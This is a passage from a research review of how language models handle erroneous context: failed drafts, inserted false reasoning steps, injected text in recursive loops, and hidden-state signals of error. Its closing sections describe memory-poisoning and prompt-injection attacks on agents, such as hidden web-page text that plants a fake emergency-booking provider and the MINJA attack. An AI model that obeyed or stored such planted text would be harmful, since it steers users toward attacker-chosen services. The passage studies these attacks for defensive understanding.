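Revision can also improve answers. In *Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models*, Gu, De and colleagues (2026) compared eight rounds of revision with independent attempts in Qwen3, Gemini 2.5 and two DeepSeek models trained on R1's outputs. Revision often improved accuracy, but generally by less than the same number of independent attempts. On AIME 2025, asking the model to answer again worked better than asking it to find and fix problems in its last response.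 When asked to find and fix problems, the Qwen3 models sometimes became less accurate from round to round. This fits the damage that the checking instruction did to GPT-OSS-20B.

Gu and colleagues then tested three explanations for the gap:

- Voting might favour the independent attempts. But applying the same vote to a chain of revisions did not close the gap, and neither did choosing the best answer in each chain with a perfect checker.
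- The longer context might do the damage. But adding up to 32,000 tokens of irrelevant code to programming problems left Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy at about 62–63%.
- Earlier answers might stop the model from trying anything new. Successive revisions were indeed more alike than independent attempts, and the models wrote much shorter reasoning traces when earlier answers were in the context. In one chain, Qwen3 gave the answer 147 in both the seventh and eighth rounds, with almost the same argument, when the right answer was 735.

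The third explanation has the most support. In Qwen3, Gu and colleagues also found induction heads, parts of the attention mechanism that attend to earlier instances of a pattern and help the model continue it. These heads linked each new answer to the previous ones, whether those were right or wrong. The researchers did not switch the heads off to see whether the copying stopped, so this is only an association.

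Better feedback improved revision enough to match independent attempts in two of three models. The model saw the results of every test its program had failed, including tests normally kept hidden. Real users rarely have such a complete set of tests.

### Cleaning the draft first

Context denoising means removing errors from the context before the model uses it. Cheng and colleagues tried two methods, both using the same model throughout. In the first, the model rewrites the draft to fix its mistakes and then solves the problem with the rewritten draft in the prompt. In the second, the model writes a general plan without seeing the draft, picks out the draft's correct steps that fit the plan, and then solves the problem with only those steps.

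The following table compares these methods with the alternatives for GPT-OSS-20B. Its last three rows concern the fine-tuned version described below.

| GPT-OSS-20B | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | HMMT 2024 | HMMT 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No draft | 51.9% | 51.9% | 40.2% | 58.6% |
| Wrong draft, told to check it | 17.5% | 18.8% | 13.3% | 20.5% |
| Wrong draft, not told to check it | 41.3% | 46.6% | 30.1% | 42.3% |
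| Wrong draft, rewritten first | 52.5% | 48.6% | 50.0% | 62.2% |
| Wrong draft, filtered first | 53.1% | 47.6% | 30.9% | 45.8% |
| Wrong draft, after fine-tuning | 40.6% | 20.7% | 19.2% | 27.8% |
| Correct draft, before fine-tuning | 73.1% | 73.6% | 70.3% | 76.8% |
| Correct draft, after fine-tuning | 50.6% | 49.0% | 44.9% | 49.1% |

On AIME 2024, both methods add about 12 points over the third row, which is the fair comparison because neither method tells the model to check the draft in the final step. Ignoring that difference makes the gain look like 35 points. Rewriting worked better than filtering for this model on the HMMT sets, but filtering did better across the models as a whole, perhaps because its plan comes from a clean start while the rewriting step is exposed to the draft. On the science questions, the larger Qwen3 scored 57.6% with no draft, 27.0% after rewriting and 58.4% after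 filtering. On general knowledge, filtering brought it only to 39.1%, far below its clean start of 70.6%.

Denoising at least doubles the computation. The same amount of computation would allow two or three independent attempts without the wrong draft in the prompt. The tests also covered only wrong drafts, so they don't show whether filtering preserves the benefit of a correct one.

### Training a model to start again

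The other remedy was to train GPT-OSS-20B to drop a draft once it finds an error. Cheng and colleagues built 80,000 training examples, half with correct drafts and half with wrong ones. For a wrong draft, they joined a check in which the model correctly found the draft wrong to a solution the model had written from scratch, which never mentions the draft. For a correct draft, the reasoning ends by reusing the draft's answer.

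Fine-tuning on these examples raised accuracy with a wrong draft from 17.5% to 40.6% on AIME 2024, still 11 points below accuracy with a clean start. Accuracy on the other three sets rose by only 2 to 7 points. Reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct final answers did no better on any of the four sets. The untrained model did better than the fine-tuned one on all four sets when the prompt left out the instruction to check.

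The fine-tuned model also made much less use of correct drafts, losing 22 to 28 points with one in the prompt. The researchers call this a trade-off between robustness and utilisation, because a model that readily abandons what is in its context will resist bad drafts but also make less use of good ones.

Whether fine-tuning helps overall depends on how often drafts are wrong. On AIME 2024, it raises the score by 23 points when the draft is wrong and lowers it by 22 when the draft is correct, so it improves the overall score only if at least half the drafts are wrong. On the other three sets, about 80–93% of drafts would have to be wrong. On three of the four sets, the original model with no draft outscored the fine-tuned model even when the fine-tuned model had a correct draft.

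The loss is surprisingly large, given that half the training examples taught the model to reuse correct drafts. The model may have become too quick to reject correct drafts, or the training may have made it worse at mathematics in general. Testing the fine-tuned model without a draft would help distinguish these explanations, but the paper reports no such test.

### Discarding the old attempt

The simplest remedy is to delete the failed attempt. *Why Retrying Fails* (2026) calculates the benefit for software agents. Let $p_0$ be the chance that a fresh attempt succeeds and $p_1$ the lower chance when a failed attempt is in the context. The chance of at least one success in $K$ attempts is

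$$1-(1-p_0)^K \ \text{ with clean restarts,} \qquad 1-(1-p_0)(1-p_1)^{K-1} \ \text{ without them.}$$

With the paper's values for a set of programming tasks, $p_0 = 0.761$ and $p_1 = 0.113$, at least one of three attempts succeeds 98.6% of the time with restarts and 81.2% without. The real benefit of restarting is probably smaller, because the formula assumes a task that has just failed still has a 76.1% chance of success after a restart, and tasks that fail once tend to be harder.

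When a conversation contains a false claim, deletion also works better than correction. *Reset Is Not Recovery* (2026) tested ways to bring a model back to its normal answers after such a claim. Deleting or truncating the history worked in all 14 cases, as expected for full deletion, which recreates the clean prompt. Replacing the history with a neutral summary worked in 11 cases, and rebuilding it from the facts worked in 12. These methods were more reliable than leaving the history in place and adding a retraction, an instruction to start afresh or a request to check the answer.

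Newer models still hold on to their earlier attempts. *AhaPro* (Guo, Qin and colleagues, 2026) studied picture puzzles in which the position and form of words or images represent a phrase. The study stopped Qwen 3.7 Plus and Qwen 3.8 Max at points where the model had a wrong candidate answer and had noted evidence against it. The model then continued either with its earlier reasoning or with only the puzzle and a standard note of the evidence and the conflict. Removing the reasoning cut how often the model kept its wrong answer from 56.7% to 25.0% of cases for Qwen 3.7 Plus, and from 47.7% to 9.1% for Qwen 3.8 Max.

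Most of the new answers were wrong too. The share of correct answers rose only from 10.0% to 18.3% for the first model (five more puzzles out of 60) and from 11.4% to 15.9% for the second (two more out of 44). When the earlier answer had been right, removing the reasoning led to more errors.

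## A false step inserted into the model's own reasoning

Errors can also enter a reasoning trace while the model is writing it, for example when a tool returns a wrong result mid-calculation. Researchers imitate this by stopping an open model partway through its trace, changing the text and letting the model continue as if the changed text were its own. Models appear to handle these errors far better than whole failed drafts, partly because of the problems the researchers chose.

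### Seven changes at five points

In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) tested nine open reasoning models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters on 600 competition mathematics problems, 231 science problems and 326 logic problems. The procedure was:

1. Take a trace in which the model solved the problem correctly.
2. Cut it at 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of its length and change the last remaining step.
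3. Have the same model write eight continuations, each ending in a final answer.

The researchers changed the trace in seven ways. They added a correct next step written by an ordinary model, or had that model paraphrase the whole trace up to the cut. They mixed random characters into the last step until it was unreadable, or replaced that step with a paragraph from Wikipedia. The other three changes were a false step, an invented mathematical "fact", and the opening sentence of reasoning about an unrelated topic.

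The paper calls a result majority-robust if at least five of the eight continuations reach the right answer, and it reports the share of problems for which this holds. This keeps a few unlucky samples from changing the result, but it can also hide real damage. If a change made each continuation fail independently 20% of the time, the problem would still count as robust 94% of the time.

Most models came close to a perfect score on this measure. The next table gives a more sensitive one, the share of all continuations that were correct, for mathematics traces cut at 10%. (The paper labels these figures only as robustness, but their standard deviations fit single continuations.)

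| Model | Correct step | False step | Random characters | Wikipedia text | Unrelated reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen trained on R1, 1.5 billion | 85.1% | 81.6% | 80.2% | 73.0% | 82.5% |
| Qwen trained on R1, 7 billion | 97.4% | 96.8% | 89.0% | 93.2% | 94.9% |
| Llama trained on R1, 8 billion | 93.3% | 91.7% | 94.1% | 93.3% | 90.5% |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus, 14 billion | 91.9% | 93.8% | 90.7% | 89.3% | 92.9% |
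| EXAONE Deep, 32 billion | 99.6% | 99.3% | 99.6% | 93.2% | 48.7% |
| QwQ, 32 billion | 99.4% | 99.4% | 98.5% | 84.7% | 96.6% |

The first column, where the inserted step is correct, is the baseline because it also involves cutting the trace and adding another model's text. Compared with a correct step, a false step lowered the smallest model's score by 3.5 points and the other eight models' scores by at most 1.6. Irrelevant text often did more harm. EXAONE Deep, one of the largest models, failed more than half the time after a single unrelated sentence.

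Accuracy was usually higher when the change came later, which von Recum and colleagues take to mean that early changes do more damage. But a later change also leaves more of a correct solution in place. As the change moved from 10% to 90% of the way through the reasoning, the smallest model's accuracy rose from 81.6% to 93.3% with a false step and from 85.1% to 96.2% with a correct one, so the harm from the false step hardly changed. With inserted Wikipedia text, QwQ's accuracy instead fell from 84.7% to 76.5% as the change moved later.

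Some of the supposedly false steps may have been correct. The researchers instructed an ordinary Qwen model to write them, but the example printed in the paper correctly restates the problem. The researchers checked that the paraphrases kept their meaning, but they don't report checking that the false steps were wrong.

The choice of problems also favours recovery. The researchers kept only problems that every model, even the smallest, had solved. This makes it easier to attribute a failure to the inserted text, but it means the models could already do the work they had to redo. The results are therefore weak evidence of how well models recover on problems at the limit of their ability.

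### Which model continues the trace

Larger models generally recovered more often. A further test suggests that recovery depends more on the model that finishes a trace than on the one that starts it. The researchers changed traces at the 30% point and had a different model finish them. QwQ's majority-robustness score was 97.1% on traces started by the 1.5-billion-parameter model and 99.3% on its own. The smaller model scored 67.1% on traces started by QwQ and 65.3% on its own.

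Repeated errors widened the gap between models. On the logic problems, the researchers inserted up to five false steps, with a paragraph of the model's own reasoning between them. QwQ's accuracy fell only from 99.8% after one false step to 99.1% after five. The smallest model's accuracy fell from 63.4% to 45.6%, and the 7-billion-parameter Qwen's fell from 94.2% to 84.9%.

### Expressions of doubt

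Reasoning models often react to inserted text with a short phrase such as "Wait" or "let me check". After an inserted passage about the American Civil War, one model remarked that its problem was about a two-digit number and went back to solving it. Von Recum and colleagues used a language model to label whether each of the 20 sentences after a change expressed doubt. In unaltered traces, 15.3% of sentences did. The rate jumped after most changes, especially insertions of irrelevant or false text, and returned to normal within about five sentences.

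A phrase that expresses doubt makes the model more likely to check its reasoning, which may bring it back to the problem. Such phrases were slightly more common in traces that ended correctly, but many traces that contained them still failed.

Paraphrasing had the opposite effect. The rewriting model preserved the mathematics but removed many hesitations, so only 6.8% of sentences in the rewritten text expressed doubt. The reasoning model continued in the same assertive style, expressing doubt in 7.6% of its sentences. It often wrote less and made more mistakes, and paraphrasing caused the most consistent loss of accuracy of any change. As with the opening words "First" and "Okay", the style of the early text affected how the model worked afterwards.

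The loss may also have other causes. GPT-5.1 compared samples of the paraphrased traces with the originals and judged 2–8% of the paraphrases, depending on the subject, not equivalent. The paraphrasing also changed aspects of the traces' style other than how they expressed doubt.

Adding the word "Wait" after each change tested the effect of doubt more directly. On the logic problems, with the trace cut at 10%, this raised majority robustness by 20.5 percentage points after unrelated reasoning, 3.0 after a paraphrase and 0.9 after a false step. Doubt can therefore cause a model to recover from unrelated reasoning. The evidence is weaker for false steps, but there was little room for improvement because eight of the nine models already recovered from a single false step more than 94% of the time.

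### The cost of recovery

Recovery makes the reasoning longer. The abstract mentions increases of more than 200%, but a few extreme models pull the averages up. These are the medians and ranges across the nine models, not counting the inserted text itself:

| Change | Median change in length | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Correct step | +6% | 0% to +404% |
| False step | +16% | +9% to +390% |
| False fact | +20% | +11% to +392% |
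| Random characters | +18% | +6% to +502% |
| Unrelated reasoning | +35% | +21% to +441% |
| Wikipedia text | +158% | +53% to +665% |
| Paraphrase | −37% | −62% to +331% |

Phi-4-reasoning-plus produced most of the extreme values. Its traces grew by about 400% even after a correct step, so correcting an error can't explain the increase. For a typical model, a false step made the trace about a sixth longer, while a paragraph of irrelevant text more than doubled its length.

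### Short solutions written by someone else

Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026), in *Fragile Thoughts*, found much larger losses in small models. They gave 13 models the beginning of a worked solution to a GSM8K problem and asked them to finish it. The solution contained one of five corruptions: a wrong equation, a change of units, a false equation attributed to the problem's author, missing steps or superfluous remarks. These are some of the changes in accuracy compared with an uncorrupted beginning, in percentage points:

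| Corruption | Average of 13 models | Ministral 3B | Llama 3.1 8B | GPT-5.2 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong equation | −18 | −58 | −35 | −7 | +1 |
| Changed units | −9 | −33 | −7 | −8 | −2 |
| False claim by the author | −3 | −7 | −17 | 0 | +1 |
| Missing steps | −2 | −15 | −3 | 0 | 0 |
| Superfluous remarks | 0 | −6 | 0 | 0 | +1 |

How much model size helped depended on the type of corruption. In a fitted line, each tenfold increase in parameters reduced the loss from a wrong equation by 17 points. The reduction was 3 to 4 points for changed units, false claims and missing steps, and almost nothing for superfluous remarks, which did little harm at any size. These slopes are rough estimates because the researchers had to assume the sizes of the closed models. For example, they assumed that GPT-4o mini, which lost 25 points to wrong equations, has a trillion parameters.

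The paper also says that even the largest models lose 20–30% when units are changed, but its own table shows them losing 1 to 8 points. Some of those losses may come from marking correct answers wrong because they are in a different unit. A typical corruption rewrites 160 minutes as 9,600 seconds, which is the same length of time, and some questions don't specify a unit for the answer.

Several features of this experiment's design could make models look less robust than they did in von Recum and colleagues' experiment. The partial solution came from the dataset and appeared in the prompt, so a model could reasonably treat it as trusted material to complete. The solutions were also short. In one example, the wrong equation gave the last total before the final calculation, and GPT-4o mini continued from it. Many of the models, including the small ones that lost the most, were ordinary models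 that don't write a long trace in which they could check the step. An 8-billion-parameter Llama trained on R1's outputs lost less than two points to a false step in its own trace, while the ordinary Llama of the same size lost 35 points in this experiment.

Problem difficulty can't explain the contrast, because GSM8K is easier than competition mathematics. The largest models did well in both experiments.

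### Ignoring, correcting or following

A model can reach the correct final answer by ignoring a false step or by correcting it, so the answer alone doesn't show which it did. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, distinguish three responses. Suppose the model correctly writes that a girl with five apples buys three more and has eight. The researchers change this step so that she buys seven more and has twelve, delete the rest of the reasoning and let the model continue. The model may ignore the change and write that she has eight apples, correct it by pointing out that the number in the problem is three, or follow it and answer twelve.

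They applied this to Gemma 2 (9 billion parameters), Llama 3.1 (8 billion) and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen trained on R1's outputs. The tasks were GSM8K, the general-knowledge test MMLU and BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. They too kept only questions that the model had answered correctly. The table gives the share of continuations with each response:

| Task | Gemma's accuracy before selection | Gemma ignored | Gemma corrected | Gemma followed | Llama followed | R1-trained Qwen followed |
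|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 86.5% | 94.5% | 1.6% | 3.9% | 12.4% | 5.1% |
| MMLU | 74.8% | 41.5% | 36.3% | 22.3% | 62.8% | 2.7% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 57.9% | 37.4% | 21.7% | 40.9% | 65.5% | 16.8% |

On easy arithmetic, Gemma almost always reached the right answer without mentioning the false step. The step had little influence because Gemma could calculate the result from the question. On harder tasks, it relied more on what was already written and followed the false step more often. Within MMLU, where every question has the same format, Gemma followed 7.5% of false steps in high-school psychology and 53.7% in global facts. This is the best evidence for the effect of difficulty, because comparisons between datasets also involve different kinds of changes to the steps.

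Jia and Mu's statistical model understates how much the kind of change can matter. Difficulty accounts for 98.8% of the variation it explains, and the kind of change for only 0.8%. But on hard arithmetic problems, Gemma followed 64.5% of changes to numbers or operators and only 18.6% of false verbal statements. On GSM8K, the rates were 3.9% and 6.5%.

The R1-trained Qwen followed false steps less often, but its results are not directly comparable with the others because the researchers changed the solution that came after its reasoning trace. If the intact trace was still in the context, the model could copy the right values from it.

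It is also hard to distinguish ignoring a false step from correcting it. A language model sorted the responses, and changing its instructions moved the share labelled as ignoring the step from 4% to 89% of the cases in which the tested model had not followed it. Two people who labelled 500 cases agreed completely on which ones counted as following, and found that the original labels overstated how often models corrected an error. On a random sample from BIG-Bench Hard, they judged that Gemma had followed 24% of false steps, compared with 44% in the original labels. The difference arose largely because the automatic marking had rejected correct answers. The 24% rate was still higher than the rates for MMLU (15%) and GSM8K (0%).

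Models are also poor at noticing changes to their traces. *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?* (Napa, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested four large open models, including Kimi K2.5 and DeepSeek V3.2, after warning them that someone might have edited their reasoning. They distinguished edited traces from intact ones only modestly more often than the 50% expected from guessing, and often not significantly so, even when the second half of the trace was missing. When told that one step had changed, they located an irrelevant inserted step 42.5–89.5% of the time but almost never found a paraphrased or missing one. However, none of these edits was a deliberate false step, and a model could notice an error without suspecting that someone had planted it.

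Reasoning models can do well when explicitly asked to find a mistake. On a test that asks for the first wrong step in multi-step arithmetic, QwQ was right 90.3% of the time and GPT-4 44.0%, according to von Recum and colleagues. These results don't show whether a model will look for errors without being asked.

### Right answers after wrong reasoning

A reasoning model can also recover after its trace ends, when it writes the final answer. In *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) began each model's trace with a short piece of reasoning by GPT-5 that ended in an arithmetic mistake. The model continued the trace and then wrote its answer. In one problem about a farmer's eggs, the inserted text gave 3 + 4 as 6. The model concluded in its trace that the farmer earned $20, but in its final answer it recalculated the sum as 7 and gave the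 correct amount, $18.

On GSM8K problems with an inserted error, three models of 8 to 32 billion parameters trained on R1's outputs reached a wrong conclusion in the reasoning trace and then gave the right answer in 55–78% of cases. They corrected the error within the trace in fewer than 6% of cases. The 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 corrected it within the trace 42.7% of the time, and 81.9% on harder problems.

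The low rate of correction in the R1-trained models seems to conflict with the doubt that von Recum and colleagues observed in similar models. The inserted text may explain this, because it was short, confidently worded and placed at the very start, and so may have set the style for the rest of the trace, as the paraphrases did.

Phan and colleagues conclude that the models detect the mistake internally without noting it in their output. Another explanation is that the models solve the problem again in the final answer. To test this, the researchers hid the question, leaving only the faulty trace, and the R1-trained models still recovered in 41–67% of cases. But the trace in their example still contains the numbers 3 and 4, so a model could get the right answer by redoing the addition. When the researchers ended the trace immediately after the inserted mistake, recovery rose to 67–80%, as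 one would expect if the models were solving the problem again.

The researchers did rule out memorised answers. On rewritten problems with new numbers and settings, the same models recovered 69–72% of the time.

### Signals inside the model

To test whether the models detected the error internally, Phan and colleagues compared their hidden states while they wrote correct final answers after normal and faulty reasoning traces. They call the average difference the critique vector. When they converted this vector into words, the highest-scoring words included "Wait", "Nope" and "wrongly".

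The difference seems to reflect both the presence of faulty text and the recovery from it. A classifier trained on the same comparison grouped 64–68% of the faulty traces that led to wrong answers with the recoveries, compared with about 99% of the true recoveries. A new classifier trained only on faulty traces still separated recoveries from failures well. However, the hidden states came from the final answer, and the model may already have written the correction by then.

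Experiments that change the hidden states provide stronger evidence. Adding the vector raised Qwen3's accuracy on GSM8K problems with inserted errors from 77% to nearly 90%, and subtracting it lowered accuracy to just above 50%. Adding the vector also improved the models' ability to find mistakes in other solutions, by about 2 percentage points overall on the ProcessBench test. Adding the model's internal representation of the word "wrong" had no consistent effect. So the vector influences checking, whether or not it represents a silent detection of the inserted error.

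Other attempts to use such signals have been less successful. In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier on hidden states to predict whether a trace by a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model would end in a wrong answer. The classifier rated a wrong trace as more likely to be wrong than a correct one 95% of the time, while the model's stated confidence was nearly the same for both. But steering the model away from the "error" direction raised accuracy by at most 4 points, and asking it to retry lowered accuracy by 3 points. Replacing half of each hidden state with one from a correct trace reduced one model's accuracy to zero.

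The classifier may mostly have detected hard problems rather than faulty attempts. When Yuan and colleagues used it to choose among 12 attempts at the same problem, the chosen answer was right 62% of the time, compared with 56% for a random choice and 75% for a majority vote. A classifier that reliably identified faulty attempts should have done much better.

Jia and Mu could also predict from hidden states whether Gemma would follow a false step. Steering along a single direction did not change its behaviour, but a stronger intervention along eight directions stopped it from following the step in 14 of 57 cases.

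### Inserted errors and natural ones

Models recover far less often from their own mistakes than from inserted ones. When Phan and colleagues ran their three R1-trained models on ordinary GSM8K problems, only 7–11% of the traces that had reached a wrong conclusion were followed by a correct final answer. An inserted slip such as 3 + 4 = 6 is easy to redo correctly, but a model's own error often comes from misunderstanding the problem, and a second solution may repeat the misunderstanding. *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025) also found that models trained to fix inserted errors did not reliably fix their own.

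Explicit correction does seem to matter for errors the model makes without outside interference. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) examined traces with at least one such failure. Those that contained self-correction reached the right answer 39 percentage points more often than those without it. This is an association, and easier problems may account for part of the gap.

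## Injected text in agents that reread their own output

An agent can work for hundreds of steps, rereading some of its earlier output at each one. How long bad text affects the work therefore depends on the agent's memory policy as well as the model. In *Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops*, Kaplanski (2026) measured how much injected text it takes to redirect such a process and whether the change lasts. Kaplanski used the dose-response method from pharmacology, with the number of injected tokens as the dose.

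### A 30-step loop with text injected halfway

In the main experiment, GPT-4o mini received a short opening text and an instruction to continue it. At each of 30 steps, numbered 0 to 29, the software added the model's continuation, of at most 120 tokens, to the running text and gave the result back to the model. At step 15, the software instead added 20 to 400 tokens of other text. The experiment used 50 opening texts of five kinds, with four runs per text, for a total of 200 runs at each length of injected text.

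The injected text came from late in another run of the same loop, which had started with a different opening. Kaplanski calls the text adversarial because it might pull the run receiving it toward the other run's subject. But it contained no command, and nobody had searched for especially effective wording.

To compare runs, Kaplanski took the last 4,000 characters (roughly six or seven continuations) of the running text after each step. An embedding model converted each excerpt into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning, and a clustering program sorted the lists into 12 groups. Texts on similar subjects in a similar style usually end up in the same group.

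Every injected run had untouched partners that started from the same opening text and differed only through random sampling. Let $Z_t$ be the group of the injected run after step $t$, and let $A_t$ and $B_t$ be the groups of two untouched runs. The study uses these measures:

- Different final state: the injected run ends in a different group from its untouched partner, $Z_{29} \neq A_{29}$.
- Noise floor: two untouched runs end in different groups, $A_{29} \neq B_{29}$. Subtracting this rate from the previous one gives the excess over the noise floor.
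- Lasting departure: the run changes group at the injection and ends outside its old group, so $Z_{15} \neq Z_{14}$ and $Z_{29} \neq Z_{14}$.
- Staying in the new state: the run changes group at the injection and ends in the group it moved to, so $Z_{15} \neq Z_{14}$ and $Z_{29} = Z_{15}$.

### Forty tokens and a high noise floor

These are the results at five of the eight doses:

| Injected tokens | Different final state | Excess over noise floor | Stayed in the new state |
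|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 41.5% | 6.8 points | 3.5% |
| 50 | 51.0% | 16.3 points | 7.0% |
| 80 | 57.5% | 22.8 points | 3.5% |
| 200 | 62.0% | 27.3 points | 13.0% |
| 400 | 67.0% | 32.3 points | 16.0% |

With about 40 injected tokens, or two sentences, half the runs ended in a different state from their partners. But 34.7% of untouched pairs also ended in different states, so the injected text added only about 15 percentage points. The 40-token figure is uncertain. Kaplanski's three estimates range from 36 to 52 tokens, and the 95% interval runs from 8.5 to 242 because the opening texts came from only five kinds of prompt. The margin of error for the untouched pairs (31–39%) is too narrow because the calculation counts each pair twice.

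Subtracting the noise floor has a drawback of its own. Kaplanski stresses that the excess never reached 50 points, but with a floor of 35% it could never have exceeded 65. Suppose the injection always changes the final group in a share $m$ of runs and has no effect on the rest, which still differ from their partners 34.7% of the time. At 400 tokens,

$$0.67 = m + 0.347(1-m)$$

so $m$ is 49%. On this reading, the largest dose redirected about half the runs.

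The content of the injected text strongly affected the outcome. In a smaller experiment, 20 to 400 tokens of off-topic encyclopedia-style text left 22–26% of runs in a different final state, and the rate did not rise with length. Text in the loop's own style changed the final state in about half of runs. Distractors in a question also do the most harm when they resemble the problem.

Kaplanski also simulated a conversation between a curious user and a helpful assistant. There, 70% of runs ended in a different state after 20 tokens of off-topic text were injected, but only 58% did after 400 tokens. If the injected text were causing the differences, more of it should not have had less effect, so much of the 70% may be ordinary variation between conversations.

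At 400 tokens, 69 of the 200 runs changed group at the injection, but only 32 of them were still in the new group by the last step. Another 13 had returned to the old group, and 24 were somewhere else. The share of runs that moved and stayed depends on how much text is compared. It was 16% with the longer window and 27% with the final continuation alone.

### Keeping or clipping the old text

In those runs the software kept only the last 12,000 characters of the running text. Kaplanski reports a lasting departure in about 36% of runs at 400 injected tokens under this policy. When the software kept everything, the rate was 53% at 400 tokens and roughly 75–80% by 1,500. Kaplanski concludes that whether the departure lasts depends on the memory policy, because a loop drifts back to its old subject once the injected text is dropped.

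That is a plausible idea, but the numbers don't support it well. The following table shows the share of all runs that met each condition. The first row uses the counts for the 69 runs that moved:

| Dose and policy | Changed group at injection | Outside the old group at the end | In the new group at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 tokens, clipped | 34.5% | 28% | 16% |
| 400 tokens, all kept | 68% | 53% | 29% |
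| 1,500 tokens, all kept | 94% | 79% | 51% |
| 2,000 tokens, all kept | 96% | 74% | 32% |
| 3,000 tokens, all kept | 96% | 78% | 41% |

If these counts are correct, the reported 36% is too high. A lasting departure requires a change of group at the injection, and only 34.5% of the clipped runs (69 of 200) had one. Of those, 13 returned, which leaves 56 of 200, or 28%.

The first column has a larger problem. The running text was about 10,000 characters long at injection, so the software had not yet clipped anything and both versions of the loop were doing the same thing. Injecting 400 tokens should therefore have moved the same share of runs in each, but the rates were 34.5% and 68%. The gap probably comes from a difference in measurement, such as computing groups separately for the two experiments.

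The policies made almost no difference after the injection. Of the runs that had moved, 81% ended outside their old group with clipping and 78% without it, and 46% and 43% respectively were still in the new group. The gap between the policies at 400 tokens comes entirely from the initial jump, which happened before clipping could have had any effect.

The software probably never clipped the injected text. A 400-token injection is about 1,600 characters long, and the next 14 steps added about 9,300 more, at around 650 each. The total, about 10,900, is within the 12,000-character limit. By the last step, the software had discarded most of the text from before the injection.

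The results at higher doses are better evidence that an injection can have a lasting effect. A 1,500-token injection fills the whole 4,000-character window, so the change of group at step 15 is nearly automatic and shows little about the model. But by step 29 the window contains only text the model wrote after the injection, and in 79% of runs that text was in a different group from the text before it. Untouched runs can also change group over 15 steps, so this measure needs its own noise floor. The 35% floor doesn't apply because it compares two runs at the same step, whereas this measure compares a run with its own earlier text.

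The share of runs still in the new group fell from 51% at 1,500 tokens to 32% at 2,000, which is odd if more text has a stronger effect. Kaplanski concluded that the drop was mostly due to when the measurement took place. When the runs continued to step 79, the rates at the three highest doses were 53%, 46% and 46%, so about half the runs were in the injected text's group more than 60 steps after it arrived.

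Long injections combined passages from several other runs. When Kaplanski repeated a single passage to reach the same length, lasting departure fell to 54–58%. Perhaps the model recovers more easily from one repeated passage than from several different ones.

These experiments have one author and use two small OpenAI models, GPT-4o mini and, as a check, GPT-4.1 nano. They measure subject and style, not correctness, so they don't show whether runs that changed subject contained more false statements than runs that didn't. The model also had no task, whereas an agent that is supposed to fix a program or book a flight has a goal in its context that could bring it back to the original subject.

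### When new text replaces the history

Some agents replace their old text with a new draft or summary at each step instead of keeping a transcript. Kaplanski built two loops like this, one that repeatedly paraphrased its text and one that summarised and negated it. Injected text of any kind left 94–100% of these runs in a different final state.

Most of that follows from the design. The software put the injected text in place of the model's output, and since the output replaces everything else, the injected text became the entire context. The model had nothing else to return to. Kaplanski therefore ran a second version in which the model saw the injected text for one step only, and the software then kept the model's own output. These are the shares of runs that ended in a different state, with 50 runs for each figure:

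| Loop | Injected tokens | Injected text kept | Injected text shown once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adds to a transcript | 80 | 54% | 40% |
| Adds to a transcript | 200 | 70% | 36% |
| Paraphrases and replaces | 80 | 92% | 32% |
| Paraphrases and replaces | 200 | 98% | 18% |
| Summarises, negates and replaces | 80 | 90% | 18% |
| Summarises, negates and replaces | 200 | 92% | 12% |

Even the last column may be mostly noise. Kaplanski lists a rate of 0% for untouched runs in all three loops, but the rate between independent runs of the transcript loop was 35% in the main experiment. The software may therefore have compared each untouched run with itself. The transcript loop's 36–40% is barely above the 35% baseline, and the other two loops have no such baseline.

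The first column is still a useful warning for anyone building an agent. If a program replaces a long history with a short summary that includes an attacker's sentence, there may be no correct text left to contradict that sentence.

### False notes that outlast the conversation

In Kaplanski's loops, the text was injected only once, and everything written after it could weaken its effect. An agent that stores a note in memory can read it again months later, with its full effect. Constantin (2026) reported in *AI agent security* that poisoned memory was one of four attacks on AI agents that separate research teams published within about ten days in July 2026.

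TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts* describes a scenario from the security company Forcepoint. An assistant reads a web page about travel disruption, where text invisible to human readers lists a company as the official provider for emergency bookings. The assistant saves this as a useful fact. A month later, the user's flight is cancelled and the assistant recommends that company. By then the web page is no longer in the context, and the user has no reason to connect the recommendation to it.

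For this to work, the agent must save the note, retrieve it in the later session and act on it. Promptfoo's *Hidden in Memory* (2026) summarises an evaluation that measures these stages separately and lists GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 among the affected models. The rates multiply, so if each stage succeeded 80% of the time, the whole attack would succeed 51% of the time, and halving any one rate would halve the total. An overall rate, like the average of about one in two that Dash and colleagues found for two agents, can't show which stage is easiest to block.

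MINJA, an attack presented at the NeurIPS conference in 2025, uses ordinary-looking queries to plant false records in an agent's memory, without needing a web page. Later queries then retrieve those records. TechRadar reports success rates above 95% for planting the records and above 70% for the attack as a whole, on GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and an 8-billion-parameter Llama. According to a January 2026 paper on agents that handle health records, these tests took place under idealised conditions. The models are also old now. An attacker's queries can affect other people only if the agent keeps one memory for several users, which many personal assistants don't.

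Correcting an error within a conversation does little to protect later sessions. If a memory program saves a false claim before the model corrects it, the next session starts with the false claim and without the correction.

### Summaries that carry errors forward

An agent on a long task also writes notes to itself. When its context fills up, the software has a model write a summary, a step called compaction, and the agent continues from the summary in a fresh context. Convective, a consultancy, points out in its December 2026 article *AI Agent Memory Poisoning* that nobody reads these summaries and that the new context has no other record of the past.

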